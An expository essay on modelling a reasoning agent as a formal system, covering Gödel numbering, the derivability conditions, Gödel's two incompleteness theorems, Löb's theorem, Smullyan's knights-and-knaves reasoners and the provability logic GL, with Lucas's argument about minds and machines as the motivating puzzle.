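# Modelling an agent as a formal system: what it can prove, what it can know about itself, and what is true

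## An agent as a set of axioms and rules

Logicians and philosophers sometimes model a reasoning agent as a formal system, which consists of axioms, a few rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, and everything those rules yield. In this model, the agent knows all and only what it can prove. Two largely separate fields use this model. In logic-based artificial intelligence, which builds reasoning software out of logical sentences, the formal system is the agent's collection of facts and its means of inference. In the philosophy of mathematics, it represents an idealised mathematician, and people ask whether a machine could match one.

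In 1931 Kurt Gödel announced that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove the standard statement of its own consistency. So an agent modelled as such a system, if it knows only what it can prove, seems not to know that its beliefs are consistent. Yet people who study the agent from outside can often prove that they are. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this difference to argue that no machine is an adequate model of a mind. His argument relies on a sentence G, closely related to the consistency statement, which Gödel's method constructs for any such system and which the system cannot prove if it is consistent. The logician Feferman quotes the central step in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*: "we can see that the Gödelian formula is true".

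The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a compact version of the argument. Let S be the mathematical sentences that a person accepts, and S+ everything that S entails. If the person's mind is equivalent to a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer), then some formal system generates S+, and Gödel's reasoning yields a true sentence G outside S+. But the person can follow that reasoning and accept G, which puts G in S and therefore in S+, a contradiction. Schwarz doubts that anyone can reason coherently about her own mathematical attitudes in the way this requires. In *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of his logic textbook, he also identifies a simpler gap. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true only on the assumption that S+ is consistent, so the person must already accept that her beliefs are consistent, and must recognise S as the set of her beliefs.

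Whether the argument can still hold despite this depends on what "prove", "know" and "see" mean at each step, and we need the model to determine those meanings.

### A small agent on the road

*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) starts from the example of a driver whose truck is 3 metres high. A sign bars vehicles higher than 2 metres from a tunnel, so the driver looks for another route. Without the numbers, this reasoning fits into a very small formal system.

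Its language has four basic sentences: h ("the truck is higher than 2 metres"), p ("the truck can pass through the tunnel"), a ("the truck needs another route") and r ("it is raining"). It has two symbols for building longer sentences, ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". The axioms are the sentences that the agent starts from:

1. h
2. h → ¬p
3. ¬p → a

A derivation rule produces a new sentence from sentences the agent already has. This agent's only rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. The agent has exactly five theorems, which are its three axioms plus ¬p and a. The proof of a is the list h, h → ¬p, ¬p, ¬p → a, a.

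The agent has no theorem for or against rain. It also can't derive ¬¬h, which follows in ordinary logic, because none of its own rules produce it. In this model, an agent's knowledge depends on its rules as much as on its axioms. From here on, the rules are those of classical logic, under which even the single axiom h yields infinitely many theorems, such as ¬¬h and r → h. An agent's theory, T, consists of its axioms, its rules and everything derivable from them. "T proves φ" means that φ is a theorem of T.

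The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* says that a formal system is generally required to have a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step uses a rule correctly. A mechanical procedure can then also decide whether a given list of sentences is a proof. Deciding whether a sentence is a theorem is harder. A search through all possible proofs in order will find a proof if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. For theories with enough arithmetic, no mechanical method settles every case.

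Modelling a machine as axioms and rules is less restrictive than it may look. After Turing's analysis of computation, Gödel thought that a formal system could be "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas". Feferman explains why. If we take the numbers that any program outputs, discard those that do not code sentences, and add all logical consequences of the rest, we get the set of theorems of some formal system. But by adding the consequences, we attribute to the machine sentences that it may never have printed.

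### Peano arithmetic

Bolander's full version of the truck derivation takes nine lines, and one of them, 3 = 2 + 1, comes from arithmetic. An agent that reasons about quantities needs some theory of numbers. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, PA. Its language contains 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and the logical symbols. The numeral for 2 is SS0. The axioms include

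- S(x) ≠ 0
- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

and similar ones for multiplication, along with the scheme of induction:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀xφ(x)

Here ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every number x". If 0 has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each formula φ, so there are infinitely many, but checking whether a given sentence has this form is routine. The axioms let us derive 1 + 1 = 2 in two steps: S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0.

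### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA is a theory of numbers and has no vocabulary for sentences or proofs, so Gödel used numbers to represent them. Many coding schemes work, as long as a mechanical procedure can convert an expression to its number and back.

Here is a small one. Give the symbol 0 the number 1, S the number 2, = the number 3, and the remaining symbols the numbers from 4 upwards. To code a string of symbols, take the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order, and raise each to the number of the symbol in that place. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes

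2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270

and the false sentence 0 = S0, "zero equals one", becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5² × 7¹ = 9450. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so 270 leads back to 0 = 0 and to nothing else. The same trick, used a second time, codes a proof: raise successive primes to the codes of successive lines. Suppose that 0 = 0 is one of the logical axioms for identity. Then the sentence standing alone is a one-line proof of itself, and the code of that proof is 2²⁷⁰, a number of 82 digits.

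Given two numbers, p and n, a clerk could check as follows whether p codes a proof in T of the sentence whose code is n.

1. Factor p and read off the exponents. If the primes are not 2, 3, 5 and so on without a gap, p codes nothing.
2. Factor each exponent in the same way to recover a string of symbols, and check that the string is a sentence.
3. For each sentence, check that it is an axiom or that it follows from earlier lines by a rule.
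4. Check that the last exponent is n.

Each step is mechanical and comes to an end. For n = 270, the number 2²⁷⁰ passes. The number 2²⁷¹ fails at step 2 because 271 is prime and codes no string. Since the whole check is a calculation, a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), expresses it. PA proves the formula's instance for each pair of numbers that passes, and the negation of that instance for each pair that fails.

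### Provability and consistency as arithmetic

With Prf in hand one can define □φ, the sentence stating that φ has a proof in T:

□φ is ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)

where ∃x means "there is a number x such that" and ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ. The notation is a little misleading, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns, because φ itself does not occur in □φ. In □(0 = 0) what occurs is the numeral for 270, that is, the symbol 0 with 270 copies of S in front of it.

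"T proves φ" is an English statement about T, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which T may or may not prove. If T proves φ, the agent knows φ, and if T proves □φ, the agent knows that φ is provable from its own axioms.

A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians state this in three ways: T never proves both a sentence and its negation; T does not prove some chosen absurdity; T fails to prove at least one sentence. These are equivalent in classical logic, where every sentence follows from a contradiction, but they can differ in a weaker system such as the driver's. If we add p to the driver's axioms, the system proves both p and ¬p, but it still proves nothing about rain, because its only rule is modus ponens.

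Since T has classical logic, one absurdity is enough to test for, and 0 = S0 will serve. The standard consistency statement is therefore

Con(T) is ¬□(0 = S0)

In the coding above, the standard consistency sentence for T states that no number passes the clerk's check against 9450. This turns a claim about what an agent could be led to believe into a claim that no whole number has a certain, very complicated arithmetical property. The word "standard" allows for other sentences that might also count as expressing the consistency of T.

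### Truth, and two kinds of sentence

So far, the axioms need not be true. The ordinary natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each reached from 0 by adding one finitely many times. A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds when "every number" and "some number" range over exactly these numbers, and + and × mean addition and multiplication. T is sound if all its theorems are true.

A sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose that workmen enlarged the tunnel last year and nobody replaced the sign. Then h → ¬p is false, so the driver's system is unsound, even though its five theorems still do not contradict one another. Arithmetical theories can also be consistent but have false theorems.

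Two classes of sentence matter especially. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", for instance "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes". A Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical check", for instance "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". The check is mechanical because a finite search settles whether any given even number is the sum of two primes. Formally, a Σ1 sentence begins with one or more "there is a number" quantifiers, and a Π1 sentence begins with one or more "for every number" quantifiers. In both, every later quantifier has an upper limit. □φ is Σ1 because it means that some number codes a proof of φ. Con(T) is Π1 because it means that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = S0.

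If a Σ1 sentence is true, some particular number passes the check, and writing out the calculation for that number gives a proof in PA. PA therefore proves every true Σ1 sentence, which Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls routine to show. A true Π1 sentence can't be proved by checking numbers one at a time, because the checking never finishes. A proof needs a general argument that covers all the numbers at once. Similarly, if T is inconsistent, a long enough search will find a contradiction, but if T is consistent, failing to find one never establishes its consistency, however long the search.

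### What "the agent knows" can mean

In this model, the agent knows φ if and only if φ is a theorem of T. This can be interpreted in more than one way. If T is PA, for example, the equation giving the correct product of two fifty-digit numbers is a theorem. Does an agent that has never done the multiplication know it?

Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, describes a reading in which the theorems are conclusions the agent holds and the theory is the agent's own reasoning context. This reading suits the driver, who might well have all five theorems in mind. It cannot describe an agent whose theory is PA at a given moment, because PA has infinitely many theorems. Bolander deals with this by calling the axioms explicitly known and the remaining theorems implicitly known, and he suggests that an agent should add each newly proved theorem to its axioms. When he writes that an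 agent knows something, he usually means that it knows it implicitly.

One may instead take the theorems to be what the agent could conclude. Feferman means this when he states the mechanist's thesis in terms of mathematical theorems "actual or potential". Koellner observes that most logical truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe, so an agent that could conclude them all would need unlimited time and memory and would have to make no mistakes.

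The theorems can also be read without any psychology, as what the axioms commit the agent to, whether or not anyone ever works them out. This is close to Bolander's "external view", on which people use the theory to describe the agent, and the agent itneed not contain any sentences. He borrows an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy. We can ascribe to a thermostat the knowledge that the heating must come on when it gets cold, although it stores no such sentence.

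Once the idealisation is complete, "could conclude" and "is committed to" pick out the same sentences, so the choice between them does not affect which theorems we can prove about T. It does affect what we can infer from those theorems about knowledge. A negative result is strongest on the generous reading, because if the agent could not reach Con(T) even with unlimited time, it has certainly not reached it already. A positive result is weakest on that reading, since the fact that PA proves the fifty-digit product is poor evidence that anybody knows it.

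A person who accepts some axioms as correct also seems committed to their consistency, whether or not it can be derived from them. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel made this point. He said that someone who perceives that his axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so "has a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms". T therefore captures only one sense of commitment, in which a person is committed to whatever can be derived from what they accept.

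### What the model leaves out

This model of an agent leaves out a great deal. Perlis complains that theories of this kind treat knowledge as fixed in a timeless world, where nobody guesses, plans, makes a mistake or learns anything new. The things Bolander sets aside include action, time, probability, the withdrawal of mistaken beliefs, and whether any program would reach useful conclusions soon enough. T also has no senses, so whatever the driver saw on the sign has to be added as an axiom. The model is even further from human mathematicians, who die, make errors and cannot take in a sentence of unlimited length. Feferman, following the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, compares the idealisation to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker's grammar allows, and performance, what she actually says.

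Logicians have reasons for accepting this. Despite his complaints, Perlis finds it understandable to get a simple view right before turning to real reasoning. Bolander argues more specifically that an agent able to revise its beliefs might recover from a contradiction, but should respond differently depending on whether the contradiction came from a factual mistake or from paradoxical reasoning about itself. Contradictions of the second kind are easier to study in a model without factual mistakes.

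For results about limits, there is a better reason to assume the agent has unlimited time and space. Feferman explains that Turing made this assumption about his machines to get the strongest negative results. If an agent with unlimited time and space cannot derive a sentence from its axioms, a more limited agent with the same axioms and rules cannot correctly derive it either.

This covers time and memory but not changes of mind, because an agent that adopts a new axiom has a new theory, and the limits of the old one no longer apply to it. A timeless theory also has trouble with self-knowledge. Perlis imagines an agent with only two beliefs, A and B. Let C be the fact that the agent has only two beliefs. If the agent comes to believe C, it has three beliefs, and C is false. If it instead came to believe that it has at least two beliefs, that belief would be true. So whether an agent can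 safely learn a truth about itself depends on whether that truth stays true once the agent believes it, and a fixed theory has no way to represent the change. Feferman has a different worry, that mathematicians do not work in a single language fixed in advance, whereas T is stated in one. These are serious objections to T as a model of a reasoner, but weaker objections to using T to find out what follows from a fixed set of axioms.

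### Inside, outside, and true

The driver's theory cannot express its own consistency, because its language has no way to talk about sentences or proofs. Anyone else can prove the theory consistent by checking that none of its five theorems is the negation of another. It would be consistent even if nobody had checked. For any agent, one can likewise distinguish what T proves, what an outside system (a second theory, usually a stronger one) proves about T, and what is true.

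PA is a more interesting case than the driver because Con(PA) is a sentence of PA's own language, so the question can also arise inside the system. If PA is consistent, then Con(PA) is true of the ordinary natural numbers, but by Gödel's theorem PA does not prove it. Koellner notes that second-order arithmetic, an outside system that adds to PA the means to speak of properties of numbers in general, does prove it. Koellner makes a slightly different division, between what a given formal system proves, what an idealised human mind could prove, and what is true. An outside system is more modest than an idealised mind, since it has definite axioms and one can ask whether it is consistent in turn.

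On this division, the two halves of the opening puzzle do not conflict. "The machine cannot know that it is consistent" means that a certain sentence is not a theorem of T. "We can prove that it is" means that the same sentence is a theorem of another theory, which we happen to accept. Second-order arithmetic, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency either, so an outsider who reasons within it cannot prove her own consistency, just as PA cannot prove its own. To conclude that minds differ from machines, Lucas needs the further premise that no formal system models the outsider in the way T models the agent.

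## What the agent can prove about its own proofs

An agent whose theory is PA can prove a lot about its own proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from three facts of this kind and the Gödel sentence.

### Three facts about self-knowledge

Write ⊥ for the absurd sentence 0 = S0, so that Con(T) is ¬□⊥. For all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
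- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

Logicians call these the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set in 1939, and Martin Löb later replaced it with these three.

By D1, if the agent proves a sentence, it can also prove that it proves that sentence. For instance, PA proves Prf(2²⁷⁰, 270), and therefore proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 0.

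By D2, the agent knows that it can chain its proofs together. If we write a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ, and add ψ as the last line, we have a proof of ψ. PA can prove the corresponding fact about codes.

D3 means the agent knows that D1 is true of itself. It is by far the hardest of the three to establish, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the proof at about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering". The philosopher Peter Smith sketches the proof in *Back to Basics* (2009). The argument that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence is elementary enough to carry out inside PA for each Σ1 sentence separately. So PA proves ψ → □ψ whenever ψ is Σ1. D3 is the special case where ψ is □φ, which is itself Σ1.

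D1 does not imply that T proves φ → □φ for every φ, which would mean "whatever is true, I can prove". D1, D2 and D3 together also do not imply that T proves □φ → φ for every φ, which would mean "whatever I can prove is true".

Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, is too weak for the conditions, although it doesn't prove its own consistency either. Smith shows that all three conditions hold for Robinson arithmetic plus induction for Σ1 formulas, and so for PA and anything stronger, provided that the formula Prf follows the definition of a proof step by step. The proviso is needed because some altered definitions of provability violate the conditions, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. The formula "x codes a sentence" trivially satisfies D1, D2 and D3, even though it has nothing to do with proof. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) stress in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates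 and consistency statements* that the exact form of the theorem depends on the definition of provability.

### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

Gödel's proof needs a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, where ↔ means "if and only if". Gödel made G refer to itself by containing a recipe for constructing G. G can't simply be the sentence ¬□G, because □G contains the numeral for G's code, and that numeral is longer than G itself.

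Take a formula with a variable x, and put the numeral for the formula's own code in place of x. The result is the formula's diagonalisation. If x has the number 4 in the small coding used earlier, then the formula x = 0 has the code 2⁴ × 3³ × 5¹ = 2160, and its diagonalisation is the false sentence 2160 = 0. Getting from the code of a formula to the code of its diagonalisation is a calculation, so some formula of arithmetic, Diag(x, y), expresses it. Now let D(x) be the formula

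∀y(Diag(x, y) → ¬∃z Prf(z, y))

which means "the diagonalisation of formula number x has no proof in T". Let d be the code of D(x), and let G be the diagonalisation of D(x), that is, D(d). Then G means "the diagonalisation of formula number d has no proof in T". But the diagonalisation of formula number d is G. T can do the calculation and prove that the code of G is the only number y for which Diag(d, y) holds, and so T proves

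G ↔ ¬□G

The same construction works for properties other than "has no proof". For any formula A(x), there is a sentence γ such that T proves γ ↔ A(⌜γ⌝). This is the diagonal lemma, and the proof of Löb's theorem also uses it.

### Gödel's first theorem

Suppose that T proves G.

1. T proves G. (supposition)
2. T proves □G. (from 1, by D1)
3. T proves ¬□G. (from 1 and G ↔ ¬□G)

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so a consistent T does not prove G. Then no number codes a proof of G, which is what G means, so G is true. Smith warns that this last step depends on how one constructs G. If T has false theorems, G ↔ ¬□G may be one of them for a badly chosen G, and he shows how to find theories with false, unprovable Gödel sentences. The G constructed above is true whenever T is consistent, because Diag and Prf match the calculations they stand for.

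Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T also proves this for each number separately. □G is therefore false, but no finite set of these theorems yields a contradiction. In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked as payable at some bank, in a world with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses the cheque, but the holder can never show that it is bad because he always has more banks to try.

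Gödel excluded such theories with an extra assumption, ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. Every sound theory is ω-consistent. If T is ω-consistent, it proves neither G nor ¬G, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. J. Barkley Rosser later found a more complicated sentence that T neither proves nor disproves as long as T is consistent.

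### The second theorem, and what the agent does know

The argument that a consistent T does not prove G uses only elementary facts about proofs. With D1, D2 and D3, we can formalize that argument within T.

1. T proves G → (□G → ⊥). (from G ↔ ¬□G)
2. T proves □(G → (□G → ⊥)). (from 1, by D1)
3. T proves □G → □(□G → ⊥). (from 2, by D2)
4. T proves □G → (□□G → □⊥). (from 3, by D2)
5. T proves □G → □□G. (D3)
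6. T proves □G → □⊥. (from 4 and 5)
7. T proves Con(T) → ¬□G. (from 6, since Con(T) is ¬□⊥)
8. T proves Con(T) → G. (from 7 and G ↔ ¬□G)

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G by line 8, but as we have just seen, T proves G only if T is inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Line 8 shows that T proves the conditional that Lucas's argument relies on, so an agent modelled by T follows Gödel's reasoning as well as he does. If Lucas has an advantage over the agent, it must lie in how he arrives at the premise that T is consistent.

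The agent also proves the converse. T proves ⊥ → G by logic, so by D1 and D2 it proves □⊥ → □G. The contrapositive is ¬□G → ¬□⊥, which amounts to G → Con(T). So T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent. Although G was constructed artificially, from the agent's point of view it is another way of stating that its axioms are consistent.

The same few steps work with any sentence φ in place of G, so T proves ¬□φ → Con(T) for every φ. It follows that if T is consistent, there is no sentence that T can prove to be unprovable in T. For example, PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3 is false, but not that 1 + 1 = 3 is unprovable in PA. Smith remarks that T "knows" nothing about what it can't prove. When the agent proves a sentence, it can also prove that it has done so, but it can never prove that a sentence is beyond its ability to prove.

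The agent loses very little evidence of its consistency by being unable to prove Con(T). An inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including Con(T), so a proof of Con(T) inside T would give no reason to believe that T is consistent. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he claims that he always tells the truth. If T satisfies D1, D2 and D3, a proof of Con(T) inside T would even show that T is inconsistent.

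### Löb's theorem

Con(T), which is ¬□⊥, is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So it is one instance of the scheme □φ → φ, "if I can prove φ, then φ". Löb showed that T proves an instance of this scheme only if T already proves φ. So even when φ is about a harmless matter, the agent can't prove that a proof of φ would be right unless it can already prove φ.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H, so H is equivalent in T to the statement that T proves H. Henkin asked whether T does prove H. The same question is easy to answer for G, but H looks as if it could be either provable or unprovable.

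Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, a well-known bad argument, but has "provable in T" where the paradox has "true". *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses the paradox to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true ...". Suppose that S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is S itself, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

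Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

1. T proves L → (□L → φ). (from the choice of L)
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)). (from 1, by D1)
3. T proves □L → □(□L → φ). (from 2, by D2)
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ). (from 3, by D2)
5. T proves □L → □□L. (D3)
6. T proves □L → □φ. (from 4 and 5)
7. T proves □L → φ. (from 6 and the supposition)
8. T proves L. (from 7 and the choice of L)
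9. T proves □L. (from 8, by D1)
10. T proves φ. (from 7 and 9)

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. In Curry's paradox the corresponding step, from "φ is true" to φ, is always allowed, so the argument proves every sentence. Here T must prove □φ → φ, which it does only for some φ. T proves □H → H, so it also proves H, which answers Henkin's question.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. If T proves Con(T), it proves □⊥ → ⊥, so it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

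Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T has no proof of φ, which is equivalent to the enlarged theory's consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, so T already proves φ.

For example, let φ be "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". The agent can prove "if I have a proof of φ, then φ" only if it has a proof of φ, and then the conditional is no use to it because it already follows from φ. The agent therefore cannot decide in advance to accept whatever it proves about even numbers. This is a problem for an agent that wants to build another agent and rely on the new agent's proofs. Yet if T is sound, every instance of □φ → φ is true.

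Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), thinks this should bother us more than it does. To prove something is, roughly, to establish it, so the instances of □φ → φ seem true by the very meaning of "prove", and he expects some axiom system for arithmetic to contain them. This starting point is doubtful, since □φ means only that φ has a derivation from T's axioms, and such a derivation establishes φ only if the axioms are true. A system containing every instance would also have to block Löb's proof by giving up a rule of logic. Some arithmetics do this, using logics in which a contradiction does not entail everything. They prove every instance of □φ → φ, but they also prove both G and ¬G, and modus ponens fails in them, which are very serious drawbacks for an agent that has to draw conclusions.

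### A reasoner among knights and knaves

In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan retells these results as stories about belief. His reasoner visits an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. B replaces □, and Bp means that the reasoner believes p at some time.

Smullyan grades his reasoners by self-awareness. A reasoner of type 1 believes every tautology, and believes q whenever he believes both p and p → q. A reasoner of type 4 also satisfies D1, D2 and D3, with B in place of □. D1 makes him "normal", which is Smullyan's term for a reasoner who, whenever he believes something, believes that he believes it. D3 means that he knows he is normal. Smullyan needs no type 5, because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that he is of type 4. He can therefore prove about himself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by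 propositional logic alone.

A reasoner of type 4 who believes the island's rules arrives there, and a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight". The reasoner now believes k ↔ ¬Bk, the kind of equivalence that the diagonal lemma provides in a formal system.

He considers what would happen if he believed k. He would then believe the native's statement, and so believe that he does not believe k. But being normal, he would also believe that he believes k, which would make him inconsistent. So far he has repeated lines 1 to 6 of Gödel's argument, and he can safely conclude that if he is consistent, the native is a knight.

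Now suppose he also believes that he is consistent and always will be. He can then infer that he will never believe k. That is what the native told him, so he concludes that the native is a knight. He now believes k, and being normal, he believes that he believes it. But the native said that he never would, so he also concludes that the native is a knave, which contradicts k. He made no mistake in logic. He was consistent before he adopted the belief in his own consistency, which was the only premise he could have done without.

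Whether the native is a knight therefore depends on the reasoner. If the reasoner stays consistent, he never believes k, so the native told the truth and, by the rules of the island, is a knight. An observer can work this out. If the reasoner trusts his own consistency, he ends up believing everything, including k, which makes the native a knave.

Suppose the native makes the same remark to a less self-aware reasoner, one of type 1 who thinks he is never wrong. This reasoner will come to believe k and also that he does not believe k, a condition Smullyan calls "peculiar". The second belief is false, but the two do not contradict each other, because a reasoner who is not normal can believe k without believing that he believes it. A normal reasoner would also believe that he believes k, so his beliefs would be inconsistent.

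The reasoner differs from PA in two ways. As Smullyan points out, the reasoner can avoid inconsistency by refusing to believe the rules of the island, but G ↔ ¬□G can't be dropped from PA, because it is a theorem. The reasoner also becomes inconsistent at a particular time, whereas the theorems of a theory T don't change over time. If Con(T) is one of them, so is a contradiction.

A story also illustrates Löb's theorem. A reasoner of type 4 is considering the island's mineral baths as a cure for his rheumatism. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, tells him that the cure will work if he believes it will. This doesn't help much, since he has no reason to think he will ever believe it. Then a native says that if the reasoner ever believes him to be a knight, the cure will work. The reasoner works out that if he came to believe the native is a knight, he would believe both this remark and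 its "if" clause, and so would believe that the cure will work. By the doctor's rule, it would then work. This is exactly what the native said, so the native is a knight. Now that the reasoner believes this, he concludes that the cure will work, without any medical evidence. For an agent that can do arithmetic, the diagonal lemma replaces the native's remark with a suitable sentence L for every φ, so the agent can prove φ whenever it accepts □φ → φ.

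### The general laws of provability

After the diagonal lemma, none of these proofs looked inside a formula or mentioned a number. They used only propositional logic and a few rules for the box. Logicians have collected such rules in a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters p, q and so on, which stand for arbitrary sentences, along with the box and the usual connectives. The axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of these two forms:

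- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

There are two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A.

The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem as T itself proves it. D3 is not on the list because it follows from the rest. The formula □A → A is left out because it would make the system inconsistent. Adding it as an axiom gives □⊥ → ⊥, then □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the rule for the box, then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and finally ⊥. Unlike GL, the modal logic S4 includes □A → A.

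We read a formula of GL as a sentence of arithmetic by replacing each letter with an arithmetical sentence and interpreting the box as provability in PA. By the early 1970s, logicians knew that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA on every such reading. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse: if PA proves every reading of a formula, then GL proves the formula. So GL contains exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove and that can be stated with letters, connectives and the box.

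The proof starts from a formula A that GL does not prove. Any such A is false at the root of some finite tree of "possible worlds". Solovay found sentences of arithmetic that imitate this tree inside PA, and they give a reading of A that PA doesn't prove. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026) gives a new proof of Solovay's theorem, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) presents computer-checked proofs of Gödel's theorems and Solovay's.

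The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanical method for deciding which formulas GL proves, so a computer can settle any question about these general laws. No such method exists for the sentences PA proves. GL's laws also hold for some theories weaker than PA and for stronger ones such as set theory, as long as they prove no false Σ1 sentences, so an agent's general knowledge of its own proofs does not grow when it acquires stronger axioms.

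Solovay also found the logic of the formulas that are true on every reading, whether or not PA can prove them. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) states both results and calls this larger logic GLS. Both ¬□⊥ and □p → p belong to GLS but not to GL, so they are laws of provability in PA that PA cannot prove.

GL also shows that many self-referential sentences about provability are equivalent to sentences without self-reference. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, then the equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution that does not contain p, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. For p ↔ ¬□p, which G satisfies, the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. For Henkin's p ↔ □p, it is any theorem, such as 0 = 0. For p ↔ □¬p, where p asserts that its own negation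 is provable, it is □⊥, the statement that T is inconsistent.

A calculation in GL takes only a few lines. This one, from *The Unprovability of Consistency*, concerns an agent that can prove its own consistency:

1. ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥) (tautology)
2. □(¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥)) (from 1, by the rule for the box)
3. □¬□⊥ → □(□⊥ → ⊥) (from 2, by the first axiom form)
4. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ (Löb's axiom, with ⊥ for A)
5. □¬□⊥ → □⊥ (from 3 and 4)

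Line 5, read as arithmetic, is the theorem of PA that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Its contrapositive is Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA). So an agent whose theory is PA can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself, and it knows that if its axioms are consistent, it will never prove that they are.

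## How proof, consistency and truth come apart

A consistent agent can't prove Con(T), but it may still prove ¬Con(T). Some consistent agents do, and so hold a false belief about themselves. Consistency is therefore only one grade of reliability. For agents that can do basic arithmetic, four grades matter, from worst to best:

1. An inconsistent agent proves every sentence, true or false.
2. A consistent agent never proves both a sentence and its negation.
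3. A Σ1-sound agent proves no false Σ1 sentence. If it proves that some number passes a mechanical check, a search through the numbers will find one.
4. A sound agent proves no false sentence at all.

An agent may belong in the lowest grade for some time before anyone notices. In 1940 the philosopher W. V. Quine published a book that presented a system called ML and ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that ML is inconsistent, as Raatikainen recalls in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. PA belongs in the highest grade, because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths.

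### An agent that proves its own inconsistency

Let U be the theory whose axioms are those of PA plus ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is U:

1. Suppose that U proves 0 = S0.
2. Then PA proves ¬Con(PA) → 0 = S0.
3. PA also proves 0 ≠ S0, so it proves Con(PA).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.

The added axiom is about PA, but U also proves that U is inconsistent. Every proof in PA is a proof in U, and PA can prove this, so U derives ¬Con(U) from ¬Con(PA). Since anything follows from a contradiction, U proves □φ for every φ, where □ now means provability in U. For instance, U proves that it can prove 1 + 1 = 3. It can't, because it proves 1 + 1 ≠ 3 and is consistent. To get from □⊥ to ⊥, the agent would need □⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem, which also stopped the agent from trusting its own proofs, shows that a consistent U does not prove this implication, so the agent can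 prove that it is inconsistent without deriving a contradiction.

Now take any particular number and run the clerk's check on it, to see whether it codes a proof in PA of 0 = S0, whose code is 9450. The number fails, and PA proves that it fails. So U has all of these theorems:

¬Prf(0, 9450), ¬Prf(1, 9450), ¬Prf(2, 9450), …

The system proves ¬Prf(n, 9450) for every numeral n, but it also proves ∃x Prf(x, 9450), which makes it ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent, because a derivation can use only finitely many of the theorems ¬Prf(n, 9450).

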